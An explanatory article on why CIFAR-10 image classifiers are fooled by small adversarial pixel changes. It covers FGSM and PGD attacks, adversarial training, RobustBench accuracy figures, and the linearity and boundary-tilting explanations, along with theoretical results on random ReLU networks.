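# Why CIFAR-10 image classifiers fail under small input changes: the linearity and non-robust feature explanations

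## What happens when a CIFAR-10 classifier is attacked?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A neural network may label 95% of photographs correctly, then mislabel nearly all of them after an attacker changes their pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described this effect and introduced the term "adversarial examples", and researchers have argued about the cause ever since.

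Two explanations for these failures have drawn most of the attention. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed them to linearity. They said a network responds almost in proportion to its input, so thousands of tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause is in the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot make sense of and a small change can reverse, and they said a network trained only for accuracy learns these along with everything else. Much of the later evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

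### Ten classes, 3,072 numbers

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each shows an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as one of 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale the values to between 0 and 1, which makes one level a step of 1/255.

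A convolutional network turns the image's 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative results with zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, and there are sometimes dozens of layers. Most networks in this literature are ResNets, which add the input of each block of layers to its output to make deep networks easier to train. A WideResNet is a ResNet with more filters per layer. WideResNet-94-16, for example, has a depth of 94 and a width of 16.

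Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each weight. It can also compute how fast the loss changes with each of the 3,072 input values, and this list of rates is the input gradient. If the entry for a pixel's green value is positive, a small increase in that value raises the loss. Anyone who has the weights can compute the input gradient with a single backward pass through the network.

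### How large is a small change?

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because fooling a classifier shows little if the changes are unlimited. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and is measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all 3,072 input values. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

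The ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of its range. The ℓ2 budget limits the ℓ2 length of the whole change to 0.5. An attacker who spreads this evenly moves each value by 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, but could instead shift a single value by half its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Because each budget allows some changes that the other rules out, a robustness figure means very little without its norm.

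Researchers report two percentages for each network. Clean accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget, so a better attack can only lower this figure.

### One gradient step, or many

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as a linear function of the input. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attack adds the change

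δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient. Every value moves by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. That costs one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.1 and drove the error rate to 87.15%, while the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. They had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 does not translate directly into the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

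Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed budget after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a random change inside the budget and then repeat

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ₋₁, y))).

Here α is the step size, and for an ℓ∞ budget the projection "proj" clips each pixel value's total change to the range from −ε to ε. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each new point, it can change direction where the loss curves. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel value that starts unchanged and keeps moving the same way reaches its limit after four steps, and then moves again only if its gradient changes sign. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the unaltered image.

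Most groups now benchmark classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues note that running 40 steps of ordinary PGD requires far less computation and tends to give accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

PGD and FGSM require the weights of the network under attack. An attacker who lacks them can build an adversarial example on a different network and try it on the target. The example transfers if it also fools the target.

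### A ResNet-50 before and after adversarial training

Ilyas and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 in the standard way, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and another by adversarial training, which uses images attacked anew at each training step.

| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
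| Adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

A budget of 0.25, spread evenly across an image, changes each pixel value by little more than one brightness level. This budget is enough to make the standard network misclassify almost every image it had labelled correctly.

Standard training minimises the average of L(x, y) over the training images, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the *largest* L(x + δ, y) that any δ within the budget can produce. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD is used to approximate it. The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights have changed since the last one. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on unmodified images by about four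 and a half percentage points.

Training on random noise protects a classifier much less than adversarial training does, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training, with FGSM as the attack, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained instead on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%.

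### Robust accuracy in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They lower a network's score whenever someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, an undefended WideResNet-28-10 was last on the list for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack (robust accuracy). The adversarially trained network that Aleksander Mądry's group presented in 2018 had 44.04% robust accuracy. The top network, a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy after training that used 300 million synthetic images. For ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, the best listed network has 84.97% robust accuracy.

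An early edition of RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy as the one above, 90.83%, and it is very probably the same network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 69.24%, so the original figure of 70.90% was slightly too high, but not by enough to matter.

Several groups have claimed more than 73.71% robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a filtering operation to the Bartoldson network and reported 75.28%. A later attack tailored to that operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score, which is a reason to wait before believing a new record. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their network is a transformer, which relates image patches to one another by attention instead of using the sliding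 filters of a convolutional network. The April leaderboard did not include it. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% for a network that deliberately uses randomness in its computation and had no adversarial training. Its attack averages over 20 random runs, which is a different test from the leaderboard's. Croce and colleagues normally exclude randomised networks because randomness often obstructs gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust.

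Defended networks are generally less accurate on clean images than undefended ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 of the 98 defended networks on the ℓ∞ list with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points. For many architectures he had to substitute a close relative, but the average loss was 7.9 points among the exact matches alone.

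It is uncertain how much further robust accuracy can rise. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated to a plateau near 90%. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the accelerators available at the time. They also examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, with some looking like a different class. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be 90.46%.

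Those two figures agree closely, but the second is based on only three people, all members of the research team. The result still suggests that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, chosen to fool a *robust* network, sometimes alters what a person sees. The test itself therefore explains part of the remaining shortfall, but not most of it, since dropping the 727 images raises the network's accuracy only to 79.49%.

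### The first guess: pockets

Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect before these budgets and benchmarks existed, using MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs and frames from YouTube rather than CIFAR-10. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. The search succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, label a random selection of pictures as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two brightness levels.

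Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise did far less damage. One of their digit networks misclassified every image after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of 0.063. Digits under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which a person could hardly read, were still classified correctly about half the time. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling almost never hits but an optimiser finds easily.

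Szegedy and colleagues compared the pockets to the rational numbers, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a toy classifier. The classifier separates positive from negative numbers correctly, except that it mislabels every rational number. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier would pass any ordinary test, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point on the line. The comparison doesn't explain why a network would learn such a rule. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was responsible, but they didn't work out a mechanism, and their own measurements fitted the suggestion poorly. A purely linear digit classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062 before it failed on every image, hardly more than the 0.058 needed for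 a network with two hidden layers.

Transfer between networks is even harder to explain with pockets. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one two-layer network and tested them on a smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Gaussian noise 1.5 times as large caused no errors in the smaller network. Networks trained on a separate half of the data also misclassified many adversarial examples. If the pockets were accidents of a particular training run, we would not expect two networks with no training images in common to share them.

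An explanation has to account for that sharing and for several other facts. Almost every test image has an adversarial example very close to it, and one gradient step is often enough to find one. The changes look like noise to people, but random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Adversarial training makes adversarial examples rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and the top network on the leaderboard still fails on more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

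## How can many tiny pixel changes add up to a wrong answer?

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that image files discard differences smaller than one brightness level, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer because of them. They showed that a linear classifier with enough inputs can still change its answer over such small differences, and then argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to share this weakness.

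### The arithmetic of a linear score

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and picks a class according to whether the total lies above or below a threshold. Write x for the image, w for the list of weights and w·x for the total, or score. If an attacker adds a change δ, the new score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

Within an ℓ∞ budget, every entry of δ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries are. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker therefore adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

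δ = ε · sign(w), which gives w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift in the score grows in proportion to n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values. Suppose every weight has the same size m and the attacker can change each value by up to ε = 8/255. If each change matches the sign of its weight, it contributes only 0.031m, but together the changes shift the score by about 96m. If the attacker instead chooses +ε or −ε at random with equal probability for each value, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is εm√n, or about 1.7m.

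The chosen change is therefore about 55 times as effective as a typical random one, although both move every value by exactly 8/255. Random noise would need an amplitude of about 1.7 to have a comparable effect, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. This explains why random noise of the same size is almost harmless.

### From a linear score to FGSM

A network's loss is not a linear function of the image, but calculus supplies a linear approximation near any given image:

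L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y)·δ.

With the input gradient in place of the weights, the same reasoning gives δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), which is FGSM. The predicted increase in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For logistic regression, which converts a single linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget.

The linear approximation is certain to be accurate only for very small changes, and 8/255 may not be small enough. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold for larger changes because of how people design networks. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is linear on each side of zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even with S-shaped activation functions, engineers try to keep the inputs in the middle range, where the curve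 is nearly straight and training works best. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linearity helps with training but also makes networks easy to fool.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first tested the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large change, a quarter of the brightness range, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits easily.

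The same single step also fooled a convolutional maxout network on most CIFAR-10 test images. The step size ε was 0.1, a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed values. If preprocessing combines several pixels into each value, no single factor converts ε to the pixel scale. The result is good evidence that one step along a linear approximation can fool a deep network, but we can't tell from it how small the change was in pixels.

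Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a far less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly near one point and fade with distance. FGSM gave a shallow RBF network a 55.4% error rate on MNIST, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The researchers also fed the classifiers pure Gaussian noise. The convolutional CIFAR-10 network gave some class a probability above one half on 93.4% of the noise images, while the RBF network never did so on MNIST-sized noise. This fits the linear explanation, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, though, because shallow RBF networks also generalise poorly. When the researchers tried deeper models with enough of this nonlinearity to resist the attack, they could not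 get the training error down.

The linearity explanation does not imply that adversarial examples are inevitable. Unlike a linear model, a network with a large enough hidden layer can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different outputs for different images, but standard training does not require it to.

### Doesn't the score grow too?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that although the shift εmn grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so does the score w·x that it has to overcome, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of the two then stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

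They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary to leave as wide a gap as it can between the classes. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took changes with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra inputs made the classifier almost no easier to fool.

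Some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made 100 × 100 images with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. An SVM separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Changing one of the 5,000 right-hand pixels by ε can move the score εm closer to the boundary, where m is the size of the pixel's weight, but the pixel's original value puts the score 0.5m further away. The attack therefore succeeds only when ε reaches 0.5, at which point the right half is mid-grey and a person couldn't name the class either.

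They also doubted that logistic regression on MNIST shows the same effect as a deep network on photographs. The changes that fool the linear model are plainly visible and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while those that fool a deep network look like faint, fine-grained noise.

The objection and the original argument make different assumptions about the weights. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose that each pixel value lies about 0.25 from its average and that the threshold is a score of zero after those averages are subtracted. If the sign of every weight matches the sign of its pixel's deviation, the score is 3,072 × 0.25m = 768m, and a shift of 96m removes only an eighth of it. If the signs are unrelated to the image, most of the terms cancel and the score is typically about 14m, so the same shift is nearly seven times the score. High dimension helps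 the attacker when the weights line up poorly with the images, so we need to know why a trained classifier would have such weights.

### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies close to the data. This can happen because real images hardly vary in many directions of the space of possible images. In a toy dataset with two coordinates, suppose the first is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the second is always very close to zero. A classifier that uses the first coordinate as its score has a boundary at a distance of 1 from every point. Adding ten times the second coordinate to the score leaves the labels the same, because that coordinate is almost zero, but the boundary is now only about 0.1 from each point. An attacker can reach it by moving a point almost entirely along the second coordinate, in which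 the data hardly vary.

Ordinary test images cannot reveal this tilt. Random noise seldom reveals it either, because in many dimensions very little of the noise points in the one direction that would change the classifier's answer.

Tanay and Griffin measured tilt from a reference classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. They calculated how many of the classifier's labels a tilt would change if the data followed a normal distribution. In one example, the data's standard deviation in the tilt direction is a thousandth of that in the original direction. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images but reduces a typical image's distance from the boundary to about a sixth.

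The researchers attributed extreme tilts to overfitting. As they gradually relaxed the MNIST classifier's regularisation, which restrains large weights, its angle from the reference rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest between these extremes. At the loosest settings, the weights resembled random noise and relied more on directions in which the digits hardly vary, and much smaller changes could fool the classifier. The boundary in the black-and-white toy problem also tilted, by about 87 degrees, when the researchers replaced 5% of the images with noise and forced the SVM to fit every image. Barely visible changes could then fool it. A linear classifier can therefore have the same kind of adversarial examples as a deep network, but linearity alone does not produce them.

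Preprocessing can make the tilt extreme. PCA whitening rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, which greatly magnifies directions with almost no variation. An SVM trained on whitened digits had a test error of 1.5%, but a change with an ℓ2 length of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could reverse its answer.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear version of this overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable, but all their experiments used linear classifiers. Like the pockets, overfitting does not easily explain why networks trained on separate halves of a dataset share adversarial examples. In the MNIST experiment, however, a moderate tilt lowered the test error, so part of the vulnerability came from patterns that help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues later developed a similar idea, which they called non-robust features.

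*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) uses boundary tilting to explain why adversarial training works. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient, which is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, would then point in directions in which real images vary. This would help explain why changes that fool a robust network look more like meaningful alterations to the image.

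### Growth with the square root of dimension

One reply to the objection about the score depends on the size of an untrained network's weights. Goodfellow's formula holds the typical weight size m fixed as n grows, but engineers normally start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the shift εmn then grows as ε√n instead of εn. The score itself stays about the same size because its random terms mostly cancel, so the attacker still gains from a larger input, but more slowly than the original argument implied.

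They proved that the same growth occurs in deep ReLU networks at the start of training. The sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries grows as √n for fully connected networks and, apart from effects at the image borders, for convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the weights have zero mean and the standard initial variance, are independent between layers, and are uncorrelated within each unit. It also assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights. The theorem doesn't cover ResNets, although the researchers expected the principle to extend to them. The assumptions about the weights stop holding during training.

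They therefore also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theory predicts a gradient sum eight times as large. After training, the gradient sum still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD, though their clean accuracy did not change. The attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level, so the experiment provides little evidence about the usual budget of 8/255.

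Copying pixels adds no information and makes the classes no harder to tell apart, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. If every pixel appears k times, a network can avoid this vulnerability by dividing the original weight among the k copies. This leaves the score and the sum of absolute weights unchanged, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. The linear SVMs on enlarged digits seem to have learned something close to this solution, while the convolutional networks did not. Adversarial training with PGD moved the convolutional networks towards it. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increased the strength of the attacks used in training, the effect of image size weakened and eventually disappeared. Clean accuracy began to fall only when the effect was nearly gone.

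During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took this as a sign that, away from the training images, a network tends to return to behaving as it did with its initial random weights. If they are right, we can also learn something about trained networks from theorems about random ones.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

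For a linear function f with random weights, the ℓ2 distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is typically about ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so this distance is about 1/55 of the image's ℓ2 norm. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the distance is about 0.5, which is the usual ℓ2 budget. Several groups have proved that ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a similar distance, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

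In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that small changes can flip the output of most ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The network's output for the original image is not large, and the gradient keeps a minimum length throughout a small region around that image, so an attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps will change the output's sign before leaving the region. They also trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling every digit to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, they found an adversarial example only a few units away.

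*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step is enough for many wider networks. If the image is scaled to length √n, the output and the gradient both have a size of around 1 with high probability, regardless of n. For smooth activation functions, the curvature is only about 1/√n, so the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n. A step of constant length against the output's sign can therefore reverse that sign, and the step is tiny compared with the image. ReLU gradients jump abruptly at very small scales, so ReLU networks needed a separate proof, which requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. Bubeck and colleagues presented their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis.

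*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is too narrow relative to the widest. If the number of layers instead grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, so an attacker has no boundary to cross. The proof also requires the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, where the power is at least 240. With the condition's unspecified constant set to 1, CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs would require a width above 10²⁰⁰. The theorem describes a limit, and no network that anyone could build meets its stated condition.

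Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of activation functions. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image. They compared their approach with proofs that use the geometry of high-dimensional data to show that most points lie near a boundary. Those proofs explain why adversarial examples are common but not why one gradient step finds them easily, whereas near-linearity explains both. They added that non-robust features are compatible with approximate linearity.

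These theorems show that high dimension and generic weights are enough to create nearby adversarial examples, even on tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly. They apply to fully connected networks with a single output, whereas CIFAR-10 classifiers are convolutional and have ten outputs. More importantly, a random network has not learned to classify anything, so changing the sign of its output does not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Training could increase the score relative to the gradient, moving the boundary farther from the input, or make the function curved enough for the linear approximation to fail. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay as nearly linear as they were at the start.

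## Are trained networks close enough to linear for that account to hold?

The answer depends on what "linear" means. As long as no ReLU in a network switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the ten class scores are an exactly linear function of the image, plus a constant. Images for which the same ReLUs output zero form one linear piece of the network. The strictest reading of the linear explanation is that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same piece.

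A looser reading only requires the scores to stay close to their tangent plane throughout the perturbation budget. The tangent plane is the linear function with the same values and slopes as the network at the original image. The path to an adversarial example may then cross a thousand linear pieces, as long as the slope hardly changes along the way. An even looser reading only requires that a step along the input gradient raises the loss.

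The linear explanation holds only if the scores roughly follow their tangent plane. The εmn calculation multiplies the slope at the original image by the size of the change, so the slope must stay roughly constant out to ε, however many linear pieces the path crosses. A useful gradient is not enough to show this, because any smooth function rises for some distance along its gradient, even one riddled with pockets.

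Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit, a 4, along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores as ε varied. The curves had long straight stretches, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This is limited evidence about CIFAR-10 networks, which are deeper and have a harder task, and the plot covers only a single digit.

### Counting the pieces along a line

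Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the strictest reading of the linearity account with an algorithm called ExactLine. It finds every point at which a ReLU network changes from one linear piece to another along a line between two images. In the first layer, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the line, so it passes through zero at most once. If the input is Q at one end and R at the other, it reaches zero at a fraction −Q/(R − Q) of the way. ExactLine cuts the line at all these points, then repeats the process on each segment for the next layer. The number of segments could grow exponentially with depth, but in practice most ReLUs never switch along a given line, and the calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

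Along the straight line from an all-black image to a test photograph, the smallest of three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks had about 2,600 linear pieces on average and the largest had about 14,000, excluding some outliers.

To test the linear explanation, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew one line from each test image to its FGSM version and another to a version with random changes of the same size. They then counted the pieces per unit of length on each line. In one example, a 3% FGSM change made a standard network relabel a bird as a cat. The FGSM line had 213 pieces per unit of length, and the random line had 129. They repeated the comparison on networks trained with PGD and with DiffAI, a method for training provably robust networks.

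| Dataset and training | FGSM density ÷ random density (median) | Standard network's density ÷ this network's, FGSM direction (median) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.78 | – |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.84 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 1.67 | 3.37 |
| MNIST, standard | 1.36 | – |
| MNIST, PGD | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.98 | 3.05 |

The strictest reading of the linear explanation is therefore wrong, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind it. But Goodfellow and colleagues made a weaker claim, that networks behave in "very linear ways", which is compatible with a network having many linear pieces of similar slope.

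A change in the FGSM direction switches more ReLUs than random noise of the same size, but this need not count against the linearity explanation. A ReLU switches when its input sum passes zero. A change that pushes many of these sums consistently one way moves them further than random noise does, so more of them should cross zero.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the same-piece assumption was stronger than the explanation needed, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every piece on the way to the FGSM image, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%. This is a more serious problem for the linear explanation, because the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the gradient further along.

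The gradient comparison still leaves some room for the linear account. It covers the whole gradient, but only the component along the attack direction determines how fast the scores change along that line. If that component stayed constant while the gradient gained a perpendicular part two and a half times as long as the original gradient, the difference would be 250%, yet the tangent plane would predict the result of the attack perfectly. A few images with tiny initial gradients can also inflate an average of relative differences. Comparing predicted and actual score changes directly would be more informative.

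The right-hand column of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks fail because they are too linear. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of robust training produced networks with fewer pieces than standard training did, although the PGD-trained MNIST network had slightly more than its standard counterpart.

### At the distance of an adversarial example

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) follows Bubeck and colleagues in distinguishing three scales of input change. At the microscopic scale, no ReLU switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. At the macroscopic scale, the network is highly nonlinear. The mesoscopic scale lies between them and is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, so the linear explanation has to hold there.

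They measured linearity at that distance in two robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. One was a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The other was a transformer for ImageNet. Starting from each test image, they moved to the edge of the budget in 100 equal steps, and at each step they computed

α = ‖∇N(x + v) − ∇N(x)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

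where N is the network's output and v is the change so far. If the network were exactly linear, α would be zero. Along random directions it stayed very small. Along the gradient direction it grew larger, as many slight changes accumulated, but it was about the same for both networks although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. For several images, they also plotted the scores on the way to an adversarial example beside the tangent plane's predictions, and the two sets of curves looked much alike. The scores appeared less linear for an image on which AutoAttack had failed.

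Melamed and colleagues put this near-linearity to use in an attack. For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary with another class is

(gap between the two scores) / (length of the difference between their gradients).

Their attack computes this ratio once, at the original image, and aims at the nine classes with the smallest values. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On the CIFAR-100 WideResNet-28-10, the new attack reduced robust accuracy to 38.79%, compared with 38.83% for AutoAttack. Across the CIFAR-100 networks it ran about 3.5 times as fast, partly because it uses only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The gain in success is tiny, but slopes measured at the original image evidently remain a good guide to where to aim the attack. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so AutoAttack already tries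 them all.

Melamed and colleagues partly answered the question that Bartlett and colleagues left open, whether training preserves the near-linearity of random networks. If all the training images lie in a flat subspace of the input space, each training step changes the first-layer weights only by multiples of training images, so the parts of those weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their random initial values. In those directions, the trained network still resembles a random one, and they proved that its gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n. The proof covers two-layer networks with a fixed output layer and a smooth activation function whose slope never falls to zero, which excludes ReLU. Photographs also don't lie in a flat subspace, although there are many directions in which they hardly vary.

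The networks in these measurements had all undergone adversarial training, so the best evidence for near-linearity comes from the networks that are hardest to fool. Melamed and colleagues accept that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale, because multi-step attacks succeed more often than FGSM.

### Controlled experiments on possible causes

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to vary one suspected cause at a time, and they list linearity among the major ones. To test linearity, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM at increasing strength. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so they found no clear link between linearity and lost accuracy. But the confidence curves were well separated, and they concluded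 that linearity is related to the high confidence of wrong answers.

Li and colleagues' test changed the size of the weights, but a linear function stays just as linear when its weights shrink. Halving every weight in a network's last layer halves both the gap between any two scores and the amount an attacker can shift that gap. Every label stays the same, with or without the attack, while the probabilities become less extreme. Weight decay also affects earlier layers and changes what the network learns, but this scaling would account for much of what they saw.

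Another experiment removed the requirement that the ten output probabilities add up to one. Under this requirement, when the probability of the correct class falls, the probability of at least one other class must rise. Without it, networks were less confident under attack. Their accuracy held up better against weak attacks (ε below 0.1) but dropped lower against stronger ones.

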